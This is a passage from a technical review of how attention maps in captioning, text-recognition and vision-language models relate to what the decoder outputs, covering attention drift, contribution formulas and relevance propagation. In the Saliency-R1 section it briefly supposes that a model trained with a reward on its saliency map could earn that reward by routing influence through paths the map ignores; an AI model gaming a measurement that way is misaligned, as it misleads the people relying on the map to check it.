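Neither Bian and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report such a correlation, and nobody seems to have compared `\frac` with `\over`. The correlation would be easy to compute, since Bian and colleagues have published their code. Reversing the text is also a good control because it lowers accuracy only slightly, so a change in the maps could not be explained by a decoder that had failed to learn the task. The accuracy results make it very likely that ρ would change sign.

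### Outputs with no natural order

In captioning, the order of attention comes from the sentence. "A bird over water" and "water under a bird" describe the same photograph, but a decoder that attends to each object as it names it would move in opposite directions for the two. Each COCO photograph has several captions, so its training targets can name the same objects in different orders. Deng and colleagues point out that captioning allows attention to go anywhere, so it doesn't directly test whether a model can track its position consistently.

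Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur (2015), in *Order Matters*, studied the general problem of writing out something that has no natural sequence. A decoder computes the probability of an output one token at a time, each given the earlier ones:

P(y₁, …, y_T) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

This identity holds for any token order, so in principle the order makes no difference. In practice, they found that some orders are much easier to learn. A network that wrote the grammatical tree of a sentence branch by branch scored 89.5% on F1, a measure of accuracy, but only 81.5% when it wrote the same trees level by level. LaTeX markup is also a tree written out branch by branch, with the whole numerator before the denominator, so its order may be convenient for the network as well as for people.

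For ordinary English text, models trained on normal and reversed sentences had the same perplexity, 86. Reversing the words within groups of three raised it to 96. This fits the results of Bian and colleagues, where full reversal hurt performance only slightly. A scrambled order would be a harsher test of whether attention follows the targets, but if it left the decoder poorly trained, the attention maps would be harder to interpret.

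Vinyals and colleagues also trained a network to find its own order for five-word sequences, with each word labelled by its position so that the words could come in any order. When training simply reinforced whichever order currently gave the highest probability, the network settled on a random order determined by its starting parameters. When they made it try many orders first, it settled on the natural order, the exact reverse, or small variations of these. One could reasonably say that the network in that experiment found an order of its own. Singh's decoder could not have done so, because its training text came in one fixed order.

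In object detection, the training targets can leave the order of the objects open. *Pix2Seq* (Chen, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to write the objects in a photograph as a sequence of tokens. Each object takes five tokens, which give the top, left, bottom and right edges of its box and then its class. The order of tokens within an object is fixed, but the order of the objects is shuffled every time the network sees the image.

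Their attention maps match this arrangement. When the network writes the first coordinate of an object, its attention is spread widely over the image, then quickly concentrates on one object and stays there until the class token. With shuffled targets, the first coordinate could belong to any object not yet listed, so no single region determines it. Once the network has written the top edge of a box, far fewer objects match that edge.

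The maps don't prove this explanation, though it is a natural one. Chen and colleagues averaged the weights over all layers and attention heads, which are separate attention computations with their own weights. An average can look diffuse even when each head is focused on a different object. Chen and colleagues also trained networks with fixed object orders, such as largest to smallest, but they don't report how those networks' maps compare. If the explanation is right, those maps should be more concentrated at the first coordinate.

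Another of their tests shows more directly that attention can follow the tokens. They shuffled the pixels of an image so that it no longer contained any objects, then gave the decoder the four coordinates of a region. In the maps they print, attention moved to that region, for regions of several sizes. No object could have drawn attention there, so the coordinates must have directed it.

The shuffled order also gave the best detection results of the six orders Chen and colleagues tried, whereas Vinyals and colleagues had found that a fixed order helped in tasks such as sorting numbers. Chen and colleagues suggest that under a fixed order, a network can't easily return to an object it skipped. The amount of data may also matter. In one experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, a bad order did no harm once there were 20,000 training examples, and Chen and colleagues trained on 118,000 images.

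### Raster order in a vision-language model

General vision-language models learn from many kinds of text, much of which describes images in no prescribed order, but they can still strongly favour one order. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from 2024, images of four coloured shapes in a 2 × 2 grid and had it continue a numbered list of the objects. In 100% of the test images, it listed them in raster order, which is left to right along the top row and then the bottom row. The images showed the same objects in every possible arrangement, so the order depended on position rather than colour. With irregular layouts, the tendency was weaker but still visible.

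To trace how the model selects the next object, Assouel and colleagues then gave it a partial description of an image and examined its internal vectors just before it described a remaining object. In the middle layers, these vectors mainly encoded that object's position, and in later layers they encoded its colour and shape. The model seems to compute a position first and then use it to look up what is there.

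To find the heads responsible, they copied the outputs of individual heads from a run on one image into a run on another. In one experiment, the second image had the same two objects in swapped places. Copying the output of certain heads, mostly in layers 18 to 21, pushed the model towards naming the wrong object, as expected if those heads carry information about position. Another set of heads, mostly in layers 21 to 27, carried the object's features.

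Each head chooses image tokens by comparing a query vector with each token's key vector. Assouel and colleagues also changed the position information in these keys directly. They computed the average difference between the keys of objects at two positions, then added it to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. When they did this to the object that the model would have named first, the model named a different object first in every case. The pixels had not changed, so the order of the list depends on position information inside the model.

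Some heads follow this order in a way that would mislead anyone reading their maps. One head in layer 17 attends to the next object while the text is still describing the current one. When Assouel and colleagues gave the model a caption that listed the objects in a different order, this head still attended to the next object in raster order, so its map showed neither the object being described nor the one the caption mentioned next.

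These experiments show how the model uses the order, but not where the preference came from. The model may have learned it from text that lists things in reading order. Image tokens also usually enter the language model row by row, which could produce the same preference on its own. Training the model further on descriptions that go column by column would help distinguish these explanations, as reversed LaTeX does for a formula decoder. Assouel and colleagues don't report such a test.

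## How a decoder keeps its place in the image and loses it

The training text sets the order in which attention moves, but at each step the decoder still has to find the next symbol in the image. Transcribing photographed words is a good task for studying this because every character has a known position.

To score each cell against the hidden state, Cheng, Bai and colleagues (2017), in *Focusing Attention*, use the network that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced for translation:

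eₜᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + V aᵢ + b)

Here v, W, V and b are learned. The hidden state reflects the text so far, so after "STATIO" it can favour cells that look like an N. It can also reflect how many characters the decoder has written, and so favour cells where the seventh character should be. In a random string, only the character count helps.

### Two zeros in a row

Suppose an image shows "7004", each character has one cell, and the decoder has written "70". The term W hₜ₋₁ is the same for every cell, so if the two zeros have identical vectors, they get identical scores whatever the hidden state is. The decoder can tell them apart only if their vectors also contain some information about position. A receptive field that includes the neighbouring characters can provide this here, since one zero follows a 7 and the other precedes a 4, but not in the middle of a long row of zeros, where the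 neighbours are zeros too.

The table shows the weights at the third step for three made-up scoring rules. The content rule gives 3 points to any cell that contains a zero. The position rules subtract k times the squared distance from the third position, with k = 2 for a strong effect of position and k = 0.2 for a weak one.

| Scoring rule | 7 | First 0 | Second 0 | 4 | Centre of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
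| Content | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| Strong position | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 3.0 |
| Faint position | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 2.7 |

Under the content rule, attention centres on the gap between the zeros, but the decoder will probably still write "0", because a blend of two zeros looks like a zero. At the next step, it may write a third zero if it hasn't registered that both are finished.

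### Attention drift

Cheng and colleagues use the term attention drift for attention that moves away from the character the decoder should be writing. In one of their examples, a photograph shows "83KM" and the network writes "831K". They locate the centre of attention at each step by averaging the centres of the cells' receptive fields, weighted by the attention weights. The first two attention centres are on the 8 and the 3. The third is on the left half of the K, which looks like a 1, and the fourth is near the right half of the K, so attention never reaches the M.

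From the output alone, the two wrong characters could be separate misreadings, but the attention map suggests a single slip. Cheng and colleagues attribute such slips to complicated or poor-quality images, and to training that rewards correct characters without constraining where attention falls.

Their remedy, the Focusing Attention Network (FAN), adds that constraint. During training, a second network crops a patch around each attention centre and uses the context vector to predict which character each pixel belongs to. If attention is in the wrong place, these predictions are poor and the training loss rises. This method requires images with labelled pixels, which made up about 30% of the training data.

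| Test set | Without focusing | 1% of images labelled | 30% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIIT5K, words from the web | 83.7% | 86.2% | 87.4% |
| Street View Text | 82.2% | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| ICDAR 2013 | 89.4% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| ICDAR 2015, incidental photographs | 63.3% | 70.0% | 70.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 1% of labels. With a different encoder, the full method gained only 2 to 3 points. These figures probably overstate the harm from drift, because labels for individual pixels could also teach the encoder to recognize characters better. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy, not how far the attention centres moved.

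### What the query encodes

*RobustScanner* (Yue, Kuang and colleagues, 2020) examines the query, the hidden state that the decoder compares with the cells. In the decoder it describes, the first query is the same for every image, yet the network usually reads the first character correctly, so the query must encode something like "first character".

Yue and colleagues then compared queries from different words of the same length. Queries from the same step were more alike than queries from different steps, even though the letters differed. For five-letter words, a linear formula predicted the step from the query with an R² of 0.956 on held-out words. At later steps, however, neighbouring queries became harder to tell apart. They conclude that information about the text gradually obscures information about position.

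If so, a decoder should do badly on text without meaning. The RobustScanner paper tested this with 500 clean images of random letters and digits, black on white. SAR, a leading recognizer at the time, recognized 59.6% of them correctly, compared with 94.0% of the words in ICDAR 2013. RobustScanner adds a second attention branch whose query depends only on the step number, and a learned gate mixes the two branches' context vectors. It recognized 81.2% of the random strings correctly.

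Their tests with parts of the system removed are more informative than the comparison with SAR.

| Query | Cells it is compared with | Random strings | ICDAR 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Ordinary | 46.8% | 72.0% |
| Step number only | Ordinary | 68.0% | 61.8% |
| Step number only | With horizontal coordinates added | 49.0% | 57.5% |
| Step number only | After a recurrent network over each row | 83.4% | 70.7% |
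| Both branches | Both kinds | 81.2% | 77.1% |

In the first row, the classifier receives only the context vector, so the preceding text can affect a character only through the attention weights. The low score on random strings is therefore good evidence that attention goes to the wrong place. The contents of the cells also matter. Coordinates give a cell's position in the image, but the query is for the fifth character, and finding it requires counting the characters before it. The row network can do this, but its cells are no longer local, which makes the attention map harder to interpret.

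The last column shows why RobustScanner keeps the ordinary branch. On real words, the text so far helps more than it harms.

Attention can also drift when the query depends only on the step number, so the text generated so far can't be the only cause. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic More*, found that in another recognizer, ABINet, such queries are similar at neighbouring steps, and they attribute drift to this similarity. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CDistNet*, show position-only attention covering several characters at once.

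### A separate map for order

Wan, He and colleagues (2020), in *TextScanner*, argue that a recurrent decoder lets errors accumulate, because a wrong character changes the hidden state that directs attention at the next step. Their network predicts identity and order in separate branches. One branch gives each position (x, y) a set of character probabilities G(x, y). The other produces an order map Hₖ, which is high where the k-th character is. The scores for that character are

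pₖ = Σ G(x, y) Hₖ(x, y),

summed over all positions. The two zeros in "7004" belong to different order maps, H₂ and H₃, so the network can separate them although they look the same. A misread character doesn't affect where the next one is.

Using the order maps raised accuracy on ICDAR 2015 from 75.8% to 80.1%. Wan and colleagues also measured localization directly and found that TextScanner placed a character within a tenth of the image width of its true centre more often than an attention decoder did. This standard is loose because a tenth of the width is a whole character in a ten-letter word.

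### Attention that is one word off

Attention can also be consistently misplaced without causing errors. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention in translation networks with the links that fast-align, a statistical tool, makes between words and their translations. For five of six language directions, the word with the most attention was the one fast-align had linked 72% to 78% of the time. For German to English, the figure was 14.9%. In the paper's example, every link appears to be off by one position, yet the translation quality was high.

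Koehn and Knowles know of no intuitive explanation for attention that lands on a neighbouring word. The architecture allows it, since the vector at one word can contain the necessary information about its neighbour. The decoder could also take in information about a word one step early and keep it in its hidden state. Cheng and colleagues' text recognizer also has a recurrent encoder, so an attention centre beside a character doesn't prove that the decoder failed to use that character's features. One would first have to check where attention falls when the output is correct.

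Some offsets come from how people label the maps. When a transformer chooses a token, it computes the attention weights at the position of the preceding token. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, asked Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, to list what is in everyday photographs. At the comma after one object, the attention heads that draw information from the image attended more to the next object than to the one just named in 83.6% of lists. Anyone who labels that map with the object before the comma will see attention one object ahead.

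### Keeping place in current models

A transformer has no hidden state that it updates from step to step, so at every token it has to work out its place again from what it has already written. To find out how, Gandikota and colleagues used strips of panels that each contain a shape and a letter, and asked the model for the letter in every panel with a given shape, such as a heart. They copied the model's internal state at a comma from one run into another. In the first run, the model had written letters from panels 2 and 4. In the second, the strip had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the model had written nothing.

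The second run should answer from panel 3 if the copied state meant "two answers done", start at panel 1 if it meant "panels 2 and 4 done", and jump to panel 6 if it meant "done up to panel 4". In layers 13 to 18, the copied state mostly acted as a count. At layer 20, it sent the model to panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. Gandikota and colleagues call this record a cursor. Because the cursor marks a place rather than a letter, the model handles repeated characters well. When the next matching panel contained the letter just written, the model correctly wrote it again in 95.8% of lists.

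Models built for reading documents also track their place. *FastOCR* (2026) reports that the attended region shifts only gradually between steps, and uses each step's region as a first guess for the next. In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a small set of attention heads in three such models that attend to the text being transcribed. Disabling these heads in GLM-OCR lowered its score on tables by 0.903 on a scale from 0 to 1, while disabling random heads lowered it by 0.032. They selected the heads using only tokens that the model had read correctly, so the results don't show where the heads attend when the model makes a mistake.

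Decoders still sometimes lose their place. On historical Uruguayan documents, *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that vision-language models left out passages at the beginning, middle or end, and sometimes fell into repetitive loops. The loops often began at long rows of dots, where neighbouring cells look alike. This looks like a decoder losing its place, but a language model can also get stuck repeating text for reasons unrelated to the image. Length alone need not be a problem, since *Unlimited OCR Works 2* (2026) reports constant accuracy over hundreds of pages.

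Current models still depend on meaningful text. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), corrupting 5% of the characters raised errors on the unchanged characters by as much as 7.3 times. Unlike the random-string result, this increase isn't clearly due to attention, because the language model can rewrite a word it has located correctly.

### How often a misplaced map means a wrong output

Drift is one of the better cases for using attention maps to explain errors. In "831K", the map explains both wrong characters, and this explanation led to a remedy that raised accuracy. But Cheng and colleagues looked for drift in images the network had misread. Diagnosing an error from a map also requires knowing how often attention is misplaced when the output is right.

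Gandikota and colleagues found that, on strips of ten panels, 3.2% of the model's answers skipped the next matching panel. The cursor was usually correct at these skips, and the error came in choosing the next panel. The heads that read the image pointed most strongly at the correct panel in 25.4% of skips, compared with 95.6% of correct answers.

Of 1,000 answers, about 949 would be correct and 32 would be skips. If those percentages apply throughout, the heads attend to a wrong panel in about 42 of the correct answers and 24 of the skips. Misplaced attention raises the chance of a skip from about 3% to 36%, but nearly two thirds of the answers given with misplaced attention are correct. About 8 skips happen with attention on the correct panel, and *CC-OCR V2* (2026) shows other kinds of error when attention is well placed.

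The estimate covers one model and one artificial task, and uses heads selected because they affect the answer. False alarms can be far more common with ordinary maps. *Hawkeye* (2026) found that two or three patches with no content held 32% to 41% of all attention in two models. In the median image, the peak fell on one of these patches for at least 98% of tokens. Anyone relying on the peak of the raw map would conclude that attention had drifted at nearly every word, including those the model read correctly.

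## How much a highlighted region contributes to the output

Even when attention peaks on the right cell, the weight doesn't show how much that cell affected the word. The decoder multiplies the weight by the cell's vector, which may hold a lot of evidence for the word, hardly any, or evidence against it. In Xu and colleagues' captioning network, the last steps from a cell to a word are simple enough to write out.

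### From a weight to a logit

The output layer multiplies the previous word, the hidden state hₜ and the context vector zₜ each by a learned matrix, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by another matrix that has one row per word. These steps are all linear, so the logit of a word w splits into three parts:

logit(w) = previous-word part + hidden-state part + zₜ · d_w

The vector d_w is the token direction of w. It combines the word's row with the matrix for the context vector, and it is the same for every image. With the gate βₜ included, the context vector is βₜ Σᵢ αₜᵢ aᵢ, so its part of the logit is a sum with one term per cell:

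contribution of cell i = βₜ × αₜᵢ × (aᵢ · d_w)

A cell's contribution to the output is gate × weight × (cell vector · token direction). An attention map shows only the weight. Suppose the gate is 0.5 and the image has three cells.

| Cell | Weight | Cell vector · token direction | Contribution | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.200 | 108% |
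| 3 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.050 | −27% |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.185 | 100% |

The first cell has 70% of the weight but contributes less than a fifth as much as the second cell. The third cell lowers the logit, although it would look like weak support on a heatmap.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. To explain why the network gave w a higher probability than a rival v, we therefore replace d_w with the difference d_w − d_v. Suppose the word is "gull" and the rival is "duck", and "duck" has the same products as "gull" for cells 2 and 3 but −0.9 for cell 1. Cell 1, the brightest, then adds 0.5 × 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.35 to the lead of "gull". The other two cells add nothing to the lead, even though one of them contributes the most to the logit of "gull".

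The formula also compares each cell with a vector of zeros, and comparing it with the average cell instead can give a different answer. The average product in the table is about 0.37, and subtracting it changes the three contributions to −0.093, 0.163 and −0.068, so the brightest cell now counts against the word. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) makes this kind of correction in vision-language models by subtracting the mean vector of all image tokens from each image token's vector, and does the same for text. Zero is a suitable baseline for measuring what a cell added, while the average is suitable for measuring what it added that another cell would not have.

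The formula's biggest omission is the hidden state hₜ, through which every cell also affects the logit. This state carries information from earlier context vectors and the starting memory. The previous word may also depend on the image. The formula treats the weights as given, although each cell's vector helps determine its own weight. It is exact for the last linear step but does not cover the other steps.

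### Weights that always sum to one

If the gate in the example were 0.01, the contributions would be 0.0007, 0.004 and −0.001, and the attention map would look the same. A softmax divides up whatever the decoder takes from the image at that step, but it can't show how much the decoder takes.

Xu and colleagues compute the gate, a number between 0 and 1, from the previous hidden state. They noticed that the attention weights emphasized objects more when the network had a gate. Presumably a decoder without one has to use the image even for a word like "of".

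Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Knowing When to Look*, gave the decoder an explicit alternative to the image. At each step their network extracts a vector from the LSTM's memory, which they call the visual sentinel. The sentinel gets a score like any cell, and a single softmax covers them all. Their grid has 7 × 7 cells, so 50 weights sum to one. If the sentinel's weight is β, the cells share the remaining 1 − β, which Lu and colleagues call the visual grounding probability of the word. (Their β is therefore the share that does not go to the image, whereas the β of Xu and colleagues scales the image part up.)

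Words such as "red", "woman" and "snowboard" had grounding probabilities above 0.9, while "of" had a low one. A word's probability could also vary with context. It was usually high for "a" at the start of a caption, where the network needs the image to tell one object from several, and much lower for "a" in "on a table". "Phone" had a fairly low probability because it so often follows "cell". In a version without the sentinel, the attention weights for "of" spread around the border of the image.

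A low grounding probability doesn't mean that the image was irrelevant. If the image led the decoder to choose "cell", it also largely determined that "phone" would follow. The LSTM also receives a summary of the whole image at every step, so both the sentinel and the hidden state that the output layer adds to the context vector can contain image information. A high grounding probability doesn't guarantee that the image contributed much, because the effect of 1 − β, like that of the other weights, depends on the vectors it multiplies.

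The values depend on the training data too. Lu and colleagues ranked the same words by grounding probability in two networks, one trained on COCO and the other on Flickr30k, a smaller collection of captioned photographs. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.483. "Crossing", "cross" and "crossed" also had quite different values, a difference that is hard to explain by how visual the words are.

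The sentinel improved the captions, raising CIDEr, a score for agreement with human captions, from 1.029 to 1.085 on COCO. Letting the network rely less on the image therefore helped, even if the number that controls this reliance imperfectly measures the image's contribution.

### Length and direction

The product of a cell vector and a token direction depends on the vector's length and its angle to the token direction. Kobayashi and colleagues studied the length first, in transformers for text.

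An attention head in a transformer applies a learned transformation f to each input vector x, then sums the results using the attention weights α. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of α f(x), the weighted vector that enters the sum, instead of α alone. In BERT, a text model with 144 attention heads, the length of f(x) typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times its average. The correction is modest for most words but large for the separator token that BERT places after each passage. This token receives very large weights but adds little to the sum, because its vectors are short where its weights are high (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words). Later work calls such tokens attention sinks.

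BERT also discounts common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the attention weights showed no such trend. In a German-to-English translation network, Kobayashi and colleagues matched words with their translations more accurately using these lengths than using the attention weights.

A long vector can still point away from the layer's output. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, account for direction by multiplying three factors: the attention weight, the length of the token's vector relative to that of the layer's output, and the cosine of the angle between the vector and the output. The results sum to one, like attention weights, but can be negative. They tested the measure on four language models by setting the vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and recording how much worse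 the model predicted text. In every model and at every removal rate, predictions worsened most when tokens were ranked by this measure, less when they were ranked by weight times length, and least when they were ranked by raw weight. The comparison excluded attention sinks.

Even this measure describes a token's share of the blend, which can differ from its effect on a particular word. The bird example from the start shows this. Its three cells had the vectors (4, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 2), and the logits of "bird" and "water" were the two numbers of the context vector.

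| Cell | Weight | Weight × length | Share of context vector | Contribution to "bird" | Contribution to "water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bird) | 0.67 | 2.66 | 0.83 | 2.66 | 0 |
| 2 (wingtip over water) | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 3 (water) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.18 |

The bird cell makes up 83% of the context vector but contributes nothing to the logit of "water". The first three columns are the same whichever word the decoder writes, so refining them can't explain a particular word. Explaining a particular word requires the token direction.

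### Evidence for and evidence against

Attention weights can't be negative, so a map can't mark a region that made the word less likely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They removed the input with the largest score and checked the model's confidence in its original answer. Removing an input with a positive score should lower confidence, so they counted a rise as a violation. They removed inputs in three ways and averaged the results, since any single way may produce an input unlike those in training.

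The test covered six tasks, most on text. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs, the region with the highest attention weight lowered the model's confidence in its answer 40% of the time. The next table gives the violation rates for all tasks.

| Score | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weight | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Weight × length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
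| Weight × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

In transformers, the raw attention weight predicts whether an input's effect is positive or negative barely better than a random score. Using vector length helps only a little because length, like the weight, can't be negative.

The score in the last row multiplies each weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. In the captioning network, the derivative of the logit with respect to αₜᵢ along the direct route is βₜ (aᵢ · d_w), so multiplying it by the weight gives exactly the direct contribution. The full derivative also includes the route through hₜ, which may partly explain why the score works so well in small models. On VQA 2.0, the score cut violations from 40% to 6%.

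The test covers only the single top-scoring input. Liu and colleagues found that inputs with somewhat lower weights more often had the expected effect, so 40% would overstate the error rate for the whole map. However, people look at the top of the map. In the simpler models, violations also became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers, because more layers give a vector's effect more chances to change sign before it reaches the output.

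### Tracing a caption back to pixels and words

For captioning, *Explain and Improve* (Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) traces contributions further back through the network than the direct formula does. Its main tool, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the logit of a word and works backwards. At each layer it divides the relevance of an output among the inputs in proportion to what each input added, so an input that lowered the output gets a negative share. In the three-cell example, this rule would give the cells 19%, 108% and −27% of the relevance that reached the context vector.

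The method continues dividing relevance back through the LSTM, all earlier steps, and the encoder, which gives a signed score for every pixel and every preceding word. These scores include contributions that pass through the hidden state, which the direct formula leaves out. The method treats the attention weights as fixed numbers and passes no relevance back through them, so it can't explain why attention fell where it did.

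Sun and colleagues applied this to two captioning networks with 14 × 14 feature grids, one using the visual sentinel and the other using eight attention heads. They then tested whether the scores identified inputs that mattered to the output.

For words late in the caption, they deleted the three preceding words with the highest relevance and measured how far the probability of the word fell. It fell more often, and further, than when they deleted three random words or the three chosen by gradient-based methods. An attention map over the image can't be tested this way because it assigns no scores to words. This limitation matters in captioning because the model may predict a word like "field" from the preceding words "in the grass in a" as much as from the image.

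In one test, researchers divided each image into patches of 8 × 8 pixels, replaced the 20 that an explanation method ranked most relevant with the average colour of the training data, and had the network write a new caption. The 20 patches cover less than 3% of a 224 × 224 pixel image. Across 9,645 object words, the original word disappeared from the caption more often when relevance propagation or one of two pixel-level gradient methods chose the patches than when attention chose them.

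The comparison is somewhat unfair to attention. Each square of a 14 × 14 map covers four such patches, so the 20 brightest patches amount to about five squares, probably next to each other. All three winning methods score every pixel, so they can spread their 20 patches over the most informative details of an object. The test supports using these methods, but it doesn't show how much of their lead comes from tracking contributions and how much from finer resolution.

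Sun and colleagues' third measure was the share of positive relevance that falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Attention did fairly well on it. The pixel-level methods matched or beat attention in the network with the sentinel, but not in the eight-head network, where each method was scored by its best head for each word. Choosing the best of eight heads after the fact raises any method's score, and a high score on this measure is a sign of plausibility more than of faithfulness. Little of the negative relevance from relevance propagation fell inside the boxes, as one would expect if the sign separates evidence for a word from evidence against it. But much of the negative relevance from Guided Grad-CAM, a gradient method, did fall inside them, so its sign can't have that meaning.

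### Words with nothing behind them

Captioning networks sometimes name objects that aren't in the picture, often because the objects are common in the training captions. If such a word came mainly from the preceding text, the image should offer little support for it. Sun and colleagues checked this on 1,742 uses of the 20 most common object words in Flickr30k captions. Of those uses, 715 were wrong.

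Various scores were tested on how well they separate right words from wrong ones. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right word scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, lowest 5% of pixel scores | 0.602 |
| Visual grounding probability (1 − β) | 0.601 |
| Grad-CAM, lowest 5% | 0.594 |
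| Attention map, lowest 5% | 0.560 |

These are the best of the four statistics that Sun and colleagues tried for relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and attention, but all of them are weak. Relevance propagation, the most elaborate method, does about as well as the sentinel's weight, a single number that the network computes anyway. An image-based detector for invented objects would be wrong very often.

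Individual cases can still be informative. In several examples, the image scores for the invented object are mostly negative, which suggests that the word came from the text. In another, the network mistook a yellow frisbee in a man's hand for a banana, and the scores on the frisbee are positive. The first kind of error could be reduced by relying less on language, and the second by improving recognition. An attention map might not distinguish them, because it could be bright on the same region in both cases.

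Sun and colleagues also used the relevance scores in training, by strengthening features that supported a word and weakening those that opposed it. On Flickr30k, this raised precision on common object words by 0.5 to 4.3 points in all eight networks they trained. On COCO the gains were smaller, and three of the eight networks got slightly worse. Scores for whole captions hardly changed. The improvement is evidence that the relevance scores capture something true about the network, at least where its training data had biased it.

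### Splitting the logit in a vision-language model

A transformer adds the output of every attention head to a running vector, which a final matrix turns into logits. The contribution formula therefore carries over almost unchanged. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, compute the direct contribution of image token p to a candidate token w as

c_p = Σ α × (v_p · d_w),

where the sum runs over all layers and heads, α is the head's weight on token p, and v_p is the vector that the head takes from that token. The gate has gone, but the weight and the product remain. The model has already computed all the ingredients while generating the text, so the map costs almost nothing extra.

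Gong and colleagues then set all negative contributions to zero. This brings back a milder form of the sign problem, because a region that opposed the word looks the same as one with no effect, though not like one that supported it. They also leave out indirect routes, in which information from the image passes through one token to another, citing earlier work that found these to be minor. *Tracing the Evidence* adds up the indirect routes.

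The simplification doesn't seem to hurt the map much. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model, blanking out this map's top-ranked pixels reduced the model's confidence in its own caption more than blanking out the top-ranked pixels from raw attention. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives another reason to prefer contributions to raw weights. It estimated how much each head contributes to the final logit and found no clear correlation with how much weight the head puts on the image. Fewer image tokens mattered to the logit than had high weights, and a few that mattered were in the background.

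Gong and colleagues also measured the share of the attention map that falls inside boxes around the part of the image a question is about. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was 19.3%. Whether that is high depends on the size of the boxes, since an evenly spread map would score the share of the image they cover. After they trained the model with a reward for raising this share, it reached 30.1%, compared with 25.3% for a version trained without the reward.

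A score is less convincing as a measurement when the model has been trained to improve it. The model could in principle earn the reward by moving the influence of other regions into indirect routes, which the map ignores. The earlier finding that such routes are minor comes from models whose training did not reward using them. However, Gong and colleagues report that answers across nine benchmarks were about 1.5% more accurate with the reward than without it, so the training seems to have changed more than the map.

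### Answers that need little of the image

All of these methods divide the image's contribution among regions, but the total contribution can be small. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted a random 75% of the image tokens before the language model received them. On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a named object is in a picture, accuracy fell by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B.

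Without any image, the models' accuracy on POPE fell to between 50% and 57%, where guessing gives 50%. Lan and colleagues point out that the encoder may already have mixed information across patches, so a quarter of the tokens can hold information from much more than a quarter of the picture. On A-OKVQA, which asks about everyday knowledge, the same models scored 38% to 51% with no image, which Lan and colleagues describe as near chance. However, A-OKVQA questions normally offer four options. If the study kept that format, guessing would give 25%, and the text alone would have helped the models considerably.

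To test reliance on the object itself, they took pictures where the right answer was "yes" and changed the object.

| Model | Original, "yes" | Object blacked out | Whole box blacked out | Object swapped for another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

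Blacking out only the object's pixels leaves its silhouette, which may be enough to recognize a baseball glove, so the second column overstates how much the models guessed. The silhouette is a weaker explanation for the last column, where a different object replaced the original and LLaVA-1.5 still reported the original in 63% of cases. The model must have relied on the rest of the scene or on a habit of answering "yes". When Lan and colleagues removed the image and added "unknown" as an option, six of the seven models never chose it.

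Lan and colleagues also recorded log P(yes) − log P(no), which measures how strongly the model favored "yes" over "no". Blacking out the object reduced this difference even in many cases where the answer stayed "yes". In those cases, the object had contributed to the difference, but the rest of the input was enough to keep "yes" more likely than "no".

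## Whether different attention weights could give the same output

Contribution formulas take the network's attention weights as given. Researchers have also tested the weights by replacing them while keeping the input and its vectors fixed, then checking whether the output changes.

A heatmap with one bright region implies that the network produced its output because the attention weight was there. One argument against this is that if the network gives the same output with the weight somewhere else, the weight's position can't have been the reason. A heatmap of the alternative weights would suggest a different reason for the same output, and there would be no grounds for choosing between the two explanations.

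### One prediction, two heatmaps

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that different attention weights can give the same output in text models. In their opening example, a network gives a film review a score of 0.01, meaning the review is almost certainly negative. The attention heatmap highlights "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". Moving most of the weight to "was" leaves the score at 0.01.

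Some networks were trained for one of seven two-way classification tasks, such as rating film reviews or finding diabetes in hospital records. Others answered questions or judged whether one sentence follows from another. The main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, so each word's vector could depend on the whole text.

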